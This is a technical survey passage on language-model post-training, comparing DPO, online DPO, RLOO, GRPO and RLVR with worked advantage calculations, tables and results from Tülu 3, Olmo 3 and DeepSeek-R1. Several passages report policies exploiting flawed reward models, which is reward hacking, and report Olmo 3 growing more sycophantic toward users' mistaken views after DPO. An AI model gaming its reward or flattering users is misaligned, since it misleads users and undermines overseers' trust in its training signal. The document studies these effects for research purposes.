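In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) first prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and every optimization is exact. This is true regardless of how much data there is or what it covers. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of "102" with "112" could score "96" too highly, just as DPO could make "96" too probable.

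They then tested the theorem's prediction on Reddit summaries, with models from the Pythia family. Offline and online training both used DPO's loss, with the same settings and number of gradient steps. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The online policies' win rates were about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policies', and this lead stayed roughly constant with less preference data. A round of online DPO improved even a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

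Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage brought almost no further gain, so a larger supply of samples wasn't the reason. A better clue is that the reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO policies did, although both started from the same network and learned from the same pairs.

Swamy and colleagues explain reinforcement learning's advantage over training on fixed pairs by arguing that judging a text can be simpler than producing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a reward model reads a finished text, while a policy's probability for each token has to reflect everything that could follow it. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the pairs may be enough to learn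 a good reward but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to derive the policy from the reward. With unlimited preference data, the advantage should disappear.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as large ones at choosing among its summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. The explanation also predicts that online training has no advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and this was tested on two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and online training gained only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary that the model couldn't see, and online training gained nothing. To score that overlap, a reward model would have to know the hidden summary, and a model with that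 knowledge could write the summary by copying it.

The two-word result is the weaker evidence, because a fixed dataset covers short texts more easily, so the coverage explanation also predicts a small gap. The hidden-summary result is harder to explain that way. All of these experiments concern summarization, and Swamy and colleagues conclude only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against its rivals. They expect a larger gap on long tasks that require planning. The programming results of Xu and colleagues fit this prediction, but they are an imperfect test because they used exact rewards.

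### The case for fixed pairs

Even if reinforcement learning performs better, the gap may not justify the extra work. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO led by less than one point on average when the data was the same. It required a reward model, a critic and constant generation, and a team might gain more by putting that effort into better preference pairs. Tang and colleagues reject the idea that offline methods must perform worse, because more careful data generation can remove much of the offline disadvantage.

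*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simplified analysis that a DPO update makes a completion more probable when it wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit reward predicts. Adding good answers to the dataset therefore lets DPO raise their probability directly.

They also tried improving a fixed dataset. Starting from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, they sampled several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to pick the best as the new chosen completion. DPO on the improved pairs beat DPO on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round with answers from the improved policy, the model won 52.1% of comparisons against the first-round model and 58.6% against the model trained on the original pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 52.7% and 52.1%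 win rates would imply only about 55% for that last comparison, so these figures are probably noisy.

The first of these rounds needs no sampling during training, so a team can generate the completions once, inspect them, and reuse the dataset. The small gain from this round also suggests that UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models, was already quite good for this purpose. But the second round helped too, and Kim, Bai and colleagues take their results as support for online DPO. The defense of fixed pairs is therefore strongest for tasks where the starting model already produces good answers fairly often and simplicity matters more than a few points, and it doesn't overcome DPO's poor results on the programming problems.

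### Online and iterative DPO

Online and iterative DPO keep the loss and replace the dataset. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more completions for each prompt.
2. A reward model, another language model or a person judges them.
3. The best and worst completions, or simply the winner and loser of two, form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

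Online DPO repeats this for every small batch, while iterative DPO trains on a large set of pairs before sampling again. The names overlap in practice. For instance, Kim, Bai and colleagues use "online DPO" for a procedure with a few large rounds.

Many versions also replace the reference model after each round with the policy just trained. This has an effect that is easy to miss. If each round reached the exact optimum for the same reward, it would multiply every completion's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale, so after $T$ rounds

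$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Four rounds at $\beta=0.1$ then allow as much movement as one round at 0.025. In the multiplication example with $\beta=1$, the policy would be right 73% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 98% after four. The added movement helps when the reward is correct, but if the reward comes from a flawed reward model, the policy can exploit its flaws more with each round, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

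Another fix keeps the original reference model. Hybrid Preference Optimization, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, applies DPO's loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. The penalty is computed from the samples' probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so no judge has to score them. It measures the policy drift that DPO misses, but it gives no feedback on the quality of the new samples.

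Once training again included sampling and a judge, much of what PPO users had learned became useful again. Teams had to generate text efficiently, choose prompts for which they had no labeled answers, and train a reward model that stays accurate on the policy's own writing. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the learned preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, and the policy's true quality rose and then fell as its KL divergence grew. PPO users had learned to watch for this kind of over-optimization, and users of online DPO can also measure the KL divergence and read fresh samples during training.

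In the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the fourth, but the answers stayed far less helpful than PPO's. A team that tracked only safety would have missed this difference in helpfulness.

Knowledge about the critic remained unused, as it had under offline DPO.

### DPO in published recipes

DPO has become a middle stage in the recipes that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the Tülu 3 recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning with on-policy data, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps this order and uses DPO for the second stage. A team working this way doesn't have to choose between fixed pairs and reinforcement learning. Because these recipes come from a single institute, they are weak evidence about how common DPO is at other laboratories.

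Olmo 3 also differs from InstructGPT in using preference pairs to improve reasoning as well as to match people's tastes. For the DPO stage, its developers took completions that no longer gave a useful training signal by themselves and paired them with much worse ones. This follows Geng and colleagues' idea of delta learning, which holds that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two completions, and less on how good either one is.

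In a made-up example, a policy and a larger model each solve 70% of a set of problems, so imitating the larger model may teach the policy little about correctness. Each of the larger model's answers could instead be paired with one from a small model that solves 20%. The larger model's answer is always marked as chosen, so nobody has to judge the pairs. If the two models' errors are independent, exactly one answer is correct in 62% of pairs, and the chosen answer is the correct one in 90% of those. With a rejected model that solves 60%, that share would fall to 61%. A weaker rejected model therefore gives more accurate labels.

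*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's preference pairs. In one set of 125,000 pairs, the chosen completions come from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. For another 125,000 pairs, a GPT model judged the completions, and the procedure also took the difference in quality into account.

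This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that a large difference didn't help unless one completion came from the starting model, since both completions in the Qwen pairs come from other models. Perhaps supervised fine-tuning had already made Olmo's output similar to these completions, or perhaps the finding doesn't apply because it came from much smaller models. The large differences in pairs like Olmo 3's might also reduce likelihood displacement. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the chosen completions became more probable, while both completions became less probable when they trained a smaller model on another dataset. They attribute this partly to UltraFeedback's pairing of answers from models of different ability, which differ more in meaning.

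But the two Qwen models differ in more than the quality of their reasoning, and DPO can learn any consistent difference between them. Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and the rate stayed high through the RLVR stage. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate more than training only on the GPT-judged pairs did. A team using delta learning therefore has to check what else separates the stronger model from the weaker one, just as a team using human labels has to check whose taste the annotators represent.

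## How does GRPO work, and what does it remove from PPO?

Much of PPO's advantage over DPO seems to come from training on fresh completions. This requires a policy to generate the completions and a way to score them, but it doesn't obviously require a critic. In February 2024, two papers dropped the critic. Researchers at Cohere returned to a much older algorithm, while DeepSeek kept most of PPO but replaced the critic with an average.

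### Is PPO more than language models need?

PPO was first tested on simulated robots and games, where the policy starts from random parameters and a few noisy updates can ruin it. A language model starts RLHF in a far better state. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that, in a fine-tuned Llama model, the most probable next token after the first token of an answer had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, had over 90%. They argue that policy gradients are therefore much less noisy in RLHF than in robotics, and that PPO's precautions do more harm than good.

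They tested two of these precautions on a dialogue model. The reward fell each time they lowered GAE's $\lambda$, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made the advantages rely more on the critic. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off slightly raised the reward. They took only two gradient steps per batch, compared with InstructGPT's eight, so the probability ratios had little time to move far enough to be clipped.

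Ahmadian and colleagues also see no reason to treat each token as an action when the reward model scores only finished text. If the whole completion is one action, what remains is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It is the policy gradient used in the multiplication example. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far, but this ignores how hard each prompt is. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) instead draws $k$ completions per prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

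$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The baseline leaves out the completion's own reward, so it doesn't depend on that completion, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update. The reward $r_i$ here includes the KL penalty for the whole completion.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference text from the dataset. RAFT, another method that needs no critic, fine-tunes the policy on the best of $k$ completions and discards the rest.

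| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four completions beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points. The largest gap probably reflects problems with that PPO run more than with the algorithm. In that run, PPO's Llama answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, and PPO lost to DPO by 30 points, whereas it modestly beat DPO in Ivison and colleagues' more careful comparison. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO. Their results still show that a model can learn well from a reward model without a critic, at least when completions are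 around a hundred tokens or shorter.

These results suggest that a critic's predictions for unfinished text are unnecessary for reducing variance, not that variance reduction itself is unnecessary. RLOO's baseline also reduces variance, and with $k=2$ it beat the average of past rewards by 3.5 to 9.7 points, though some of this may come from sampling each prompt twice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMax*, reached a similar conclusion from three properties of the task that PPO doesn't exploit: text is quick to generate, each token leads to a known next state, and the reward is for the whole completion.

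### The group replaces the critic

DeepSeek wanted a model that was good at mathematics. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, give two reasons for removing the critic. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because it must make accurate predictions at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. One step of their algorithm, GRPO, goes as follows:

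1. The policy samples a group of $G$ completions to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a verifier gives each completion a reward.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is the completion's advantage.
4. Every token in the completion gets that same advantage, and the optimizer updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty.

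In symbols, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of token $t$ in completion $i$, $|y_i|$ is the completion's length and $D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty for that token.

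Suppose the policy answers "What is 17 × 6?" eight times and gets two right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct completion an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. RLOO would subtract the mean reward of the other seven completions, giving each correct completion 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and each wrong one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

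| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Within each row, GRPO's advantages are a fixed multiple of RLOO's, so both push the policy in the same direction. According to Lambert, they differ mainly in where they apply the KL penalty and whether they clip. The multiple varies between rows, from 1.75 when half the answers are right to 2.65 when only one is right or wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, a weighting that researchers soon questioned.

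A group's mean is also a rough baseline. The policy in this example is right half the time, so a good critic would have predicted 0.5 before the first token, but this group happened to average 0.25. The mean is typically off by about 0.18 with eight completions and by about 0.06 with 64, the number Shao and colleagues used.

GRPO also does not identify which part of a completion was wrong, because every token in the completion gets the same advantage. In "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so 108", the correct first step gets −0.58, just as the mistake does. Other completions in the group can partly correct this. If both correct completions and three of the wrong ones begin with "10 × 6 is 60", the advantages on that step add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ +1.73, ignoring differences in length. But long completions soon diverge, and after that the group has no other completion with the same token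 to compare.

### When every reward is the same

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy. PPO can still learn from these answers because it compares each reward with a critic's prediction. With $\lambda=1$ and a predicted reward of 0.1, each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.1.

This happens often on hard prompts. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and at a 1% success rate, 92% contain none. Groups of 64 reduce these figures to 0.1% and 53%, but they waste samples on easy prompts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the problem with two questions. The policy first solves the harder one on its tenth attempt, so a group of eight contains no correct answer, while two to four attempts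 at the easier one are enough to produce both right and wrong answers.

### The KL penalty and the clip

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so it affects the advantages. Shao and colleagues moved it into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple, and estimate it for each token as

$$D=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

On samples drawn from the current policy, GRPO's KL estimate has the same average as PPO's $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it is never negative. It is 0.19 for a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and 0.31 for one that is half as probable. PPO's version gives 0.69 and −0.69 for the same tokens.

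In the gradient, the penalty amounts to adding $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to the token's advantage. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value Shao and colleagues use, a token ten times as probable as under the reference model gets −0.036, and one a tenth as probable gets +0.36. The penalty therefore resists large losses of probability much more than large gains. It still applies when all the rewards in a group are equal, so the update then moves the policy slightly back toward the reference model.

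GRPO keeps PPO's clip, but the clip had no effect in DeepSeek's own experiments. Shao and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so the probability ratio was always 1, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) notes. In *GPG* (2026), Chu, Huang and colleagues apply the argument of *Back to Basics* to GRPO as well, and consider its surrogate loss and KL control over-engineered for pretrained models.

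### What DeepSeekMath showed

Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on 776,000 worked solutions. For GRPO they used about 144,000 of the same questions, all related to the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and limited completions to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy rose on these two benchmarks and on two Chinese ones that the GRPO questions did not target:

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
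|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH, competition problems | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh, school mathematics in Chinese | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH, Chinese elementary school tests | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The paper shows that GRPO can improve a strong model with less memory. But it reports no PPO run from the same starting model, so it doesn't establish that the group average is as good as a critic.

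Shao and colleagues also compared training methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The simplest method fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers. Sampling these answers from the current policy instead of the starting model gave similar results at first but clearly better ones later, when the policy had drifted from the starting model. GRPO outperformed both versions. Unlike them, it also lowers the probability of poor answers and scales each update according to the reward, but the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

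The best results came from process supervision, in which a reward model scores every step of a solution as well as the end. GRPO then normalizes all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Take a group of two, one right ("10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so 102") and one wrong (with 48 and 108), and suppose that the reward model gives 0.9 to every step before the error and 0.1 from the error on:

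| Step | Right answer, outcome only | Right answer, process | Wrong answer, outcome only | Wrong answer, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 | +1 | +2.12 | −1 | −2.12 |
| 7 × 6 | +1 | +1.41 | −1 | −2.83 |
| Sum | +1 | +0.71 | −1 | −1.41 |

The first step is the same in both answers, so its advantages cancel under either scheme. Process supervision puts the largest penalty on the actual error. But the sums grow with the number of steps, which could encourage the policy to pad a good solution. Shao and colleagues show the benefit of process supervision only in a plot, without giving its size.

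GRPO made the most common of several sampled answers more likely to be right, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. Shao and colleagues conclude that training mostly increased the frequency of correct answers the model could already produce. They suspect that reusing the fine-tuning questions and using a simple sampling method contributed to this.

All the rewards in the GRPO runs came from learned reward models. Shao and colleagues could check final answers with a rule, but they used it to label training data for a reward model, which then scored the completions. Adopting GRPO and scoring completions with a verifier are therefore separate changes, although DeepSeek-R1 later popularized the combination.

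### Groups of two and DPO

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update has a simple form. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct completions in a group, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. If $k$ of $G$ completions are correct, and one leaves aside clipping, the KL penalty and differences in length, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

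The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that this factor sets the size of the update, which is largest when half the answers are right. The difference between the two averages is also the average difference over every pair of one correct and one wrong completion. The group with two correct answers out of eight has 12 such pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast over these pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO then use the same pairwise gradients with different positive weights.

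In a group of two with one right answer, the advantages are +1 and −1, so GRPO raises the log-probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, as DPO does. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) found that groups of two performed on par with groups of 16, with an eighth of the rollouts and over 70% less training time. This suggests that GRPO learns mostly from the contrast between good and bad completions and doesn't depend on a precise baseline.

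Small groups are less useful on hard prompts because their completions more often all get the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. At a 10% success rate, 82% of pairs contain two wrong answers or two right ones, while only 19% of groups of 16 are all wrong or all right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends pairs mainly for prompts that the policy solves 30–70% of the time. With a learned reward model, pairs also lose the size of the reward difference, as they do in DPO. Rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 become advantages of +1 and −1. Ahmadian and colleagues show that RLOO with two completions weights the contrast between them by their difference in reward, so it would give +0.04 and −0.04.

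GRPO resembles DPO only in the form of a single update. DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy ranks it correctly. GRPO has no such weight, but it samples again after every batch, so a wrong answer that has become improbable rarely appears and the policy stops being pushed away from it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places DPO outside the family of methods that runs from REINFORCE to GRPO, because DPO replaces the expected-reward objective with one derived from preference data. GRPO is most similar to online DPO, which also trains on fresh pairs.

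### What changed for a PPO user

A team that moves from PPO to GRPO no longer has to initialize a critic, train it in advance or choose $\lambda$. At 7 billion parameters, memory use falls from 252 GB to 140 GB by the earlier calculation. Reward whitening also becomes mostly unnecessary, because subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary zero point of each prompt's rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the reward model's scale. The team still has to choose any fixed reward for unfinished completions as carefully as before.

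Most of the rest of PPO practice carried over to GRPO. Teams still began with supervised fine-tuning, needed fast generation and a reward model that stayed accurate on the policy's own text, and read samples and watched length and KL divergence. A team that took several steps per batch could keep its clipping range, but it needed a new value of $\beta$. This is because PPO weighs the KL penalty against raw rewards, while GRPO weighs it against advantages that always have a standard deviation of 1 within a group.

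With GRPO, teams also had to choose prompts by difficulty and decide how to divide the rollouts among them. If DeepSeek's batch size of 1,024 counts completions, each update used only 16 different questions, where PPO could have used 1,024. Larger groups give a better baseline and more chances of a rare success, but they leave room for fewer prompts. As the policy improves, a problem it once solved half the time may produce only correct answers, so teams had to track how many groups had identical rewards and replace the prompts that no longer gave a training signal.

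## What changed when a program checked the answers?

DeepSeekMath still relied on learned reward models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks each completion, and the result is the reward.

### From prompt to reward

One RLVR step goes as follows:

1. The training code draws a prompt that comes with something to check against, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem, the correct option of a multiple-choice question, or a set of tests for a program.
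2. The policy writes a completion, usually some reasoning followed by an answer in a prescribed place, such as inside a box.
3. The verifier extracts the answer and compares it with the stored one, or runs the code on the tests.
4. The completion earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, and PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy.

The verifier scores only the extracted answer. "10 × 6 is 50 and 7 × 6 is 52, so 102" gets a reward of 1 although both products are wrong. "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so one hundred and two" is correct but gets 0 if the verifier looks only for digits.

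### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. Lambert's launch post, *Tülu 3*, describes it as ordinary RLHF with a scoring function in place of the reward model. Ai2 ran it with PPO on models already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. According to the post, RLVR raised average performance rather than improving one score at the expense of others.

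In February 2025 Ai2 repeated the last training stage with GRPO and released the result as Tülu 3.1. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* reports that the new 8-billion-parameter model beat the old one on almost all of its evaluations. But the model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, also mentions further tuning of the settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much GRPO contributed. Modular's summary of the card gives a GSM8K score of 90.0%, up from 76.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, but part of that gain comes from the DPO stage in between.

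Also according to the card, GRPO needed no reward model. A verifier already supplied Tülu 3's rewards, so PPO probably needed a reward model only to initialize its critic, as in InstructGPT.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

Two months after Tülu 3, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model could learn from verifiable rewards alone. For the first of its two models, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek suspected that human-written solutions would limit the policy, since they often leave out the reflection and checking that lead to an answer. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

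DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections. A format reward for using the markers had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 completions per question. That makes 5.3 million completions, about 21 times as many as InstructGPT used. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

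On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Completions grew steadily longer although nothing rewarded length, and the policy increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on completions from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

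DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. It adds that retraining the reward models to keep up would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process.

R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and wasn't good at much besides reasoning. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in several stages:

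| Model | Stage that produced it | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the pretrained model | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | RLVR, with a bonus for staying in one language | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
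| R1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The extra stages together added only about two points on AIME. They improved chat far more, with the largest gain coming from the last stage. That stage kept RLHF for general requests, using reward models, one of which DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because the policy began to exploit them in longer runs.

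### What teams could drop and what they had to learn

For checkable tasks, teams no longer needed people to compare completions or a reward model that had to be trained and kept accurate as the policy changed. Stored answers were also more reliable than labelers' choices, at least for problems as simple as arithmetic. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLVR had become the dominant way of training reasoning models by March 2026, and GRPO was its de facto algorithm.

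But verifiers make mistakes too, and GRPO can magnify them. Suppose two of eight completions are correct, but the verifier marks one of them wrong. The one marked correct gets an advantage of +2.65 instead of +1.73, and the one marked wrong gets −0.38, the same as an incorrect answer. Verifiers also reward lucky guesses. If a policy guesses at random on a question with four options, 90% of groups of eight contain at least one correct guess, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions.

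To prepare data whose answers a program could check, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. For several thousand programming problems without public tests, it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions time out. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions.

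As with any use of GRPO, teams also had to choose prompts of suitable difficulty. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) split tasks from five simulated environments, including a web shop and a household, into easy and hard sets, then trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on different selections. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, so a team doesn't have to start with the tasks it cares about most.

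Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order did best in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, while mixed, hard-only or easy-only training did best in the others, so easy-to-hard is a reasonable default but not always the best choice. Skills carried over much less well between environments. Training in one environment changed the average score in the other four by between −3 and +7 points.

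The most important requirement was a good starting model, because RLVR can only reinforce correct completions that the policy samples. DeepSeek says V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining. The web pages in its training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include these on purpose. V3-Base could therefore already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to do anything it couldn't do before.

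### New ability or more reliable use of the old?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $k=1$ it is ordinary accuracy, while a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all. In this made-up example, RLVR improves the first at the expense of the second:

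| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models were ahead at $k=1$, but their starting models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

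A model might reach a correct numerical answer by chance in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. For 24 of the starting model's 25 problems, at least one chain of reasoning was valid. Results were similar on coding problems, where a program that passes a full set of tests is even harder to produce by guessing.

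The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained models with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three other algorithms, then measured how far each model's pass@1 fell below the starting model's pass@256. The gap was 42.6 points for the best algorithm and 43.9 for GRPO. Distillation, in this case fine-tuning on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, did raise pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can add new ones. DeepSeekMath had reported similar evidence about reinforcement learning a year earlier.

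**Is the crossover real?** Chen Yang argues in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) that many published pass@k curves don't establish a crossover, in which the RLVR model is ahead at some small $k$ and behind at some larger one. The points on a curve all reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each $k$ aren't enough to show that two curves cross. Yang instead required evidence of both the lead and the deficit, using a margin of error that covers the whole curve. Of nine public models tested under the usual token limits, only one passed, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. Yang retested four models from Yue and colleagues' study, and three failed even before that correction.

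Token limits distort the comparison too. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the RLVR model built on it, and the verifier marks an unfinished attempt as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems at the highest limit, after removing overlaps with the training data of one of them:

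| RLVR model | Lead over starting model at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Crossover confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So crossovers exist, but they are small and don't always occur. The failures to confirm the earlier ones are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem would have confirmed a real crossover of the size estimated for ProRL only 14% of the time. Yang also trained a small Qwen model with GRPO in four ways, and all four versions fell behind the starting model at about $k=200$ and stayed behind up to $k=4{,}096$.

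**Which problems does the model stop solving?** Yang found that RLVR makes some hard problems easier and others harder. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most of the problems that a starting model had solved only once became several times easier, but the solve rate fell to zero on 2–3% of the problems it could solve. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to each of these, often the one that the starting model had favored.

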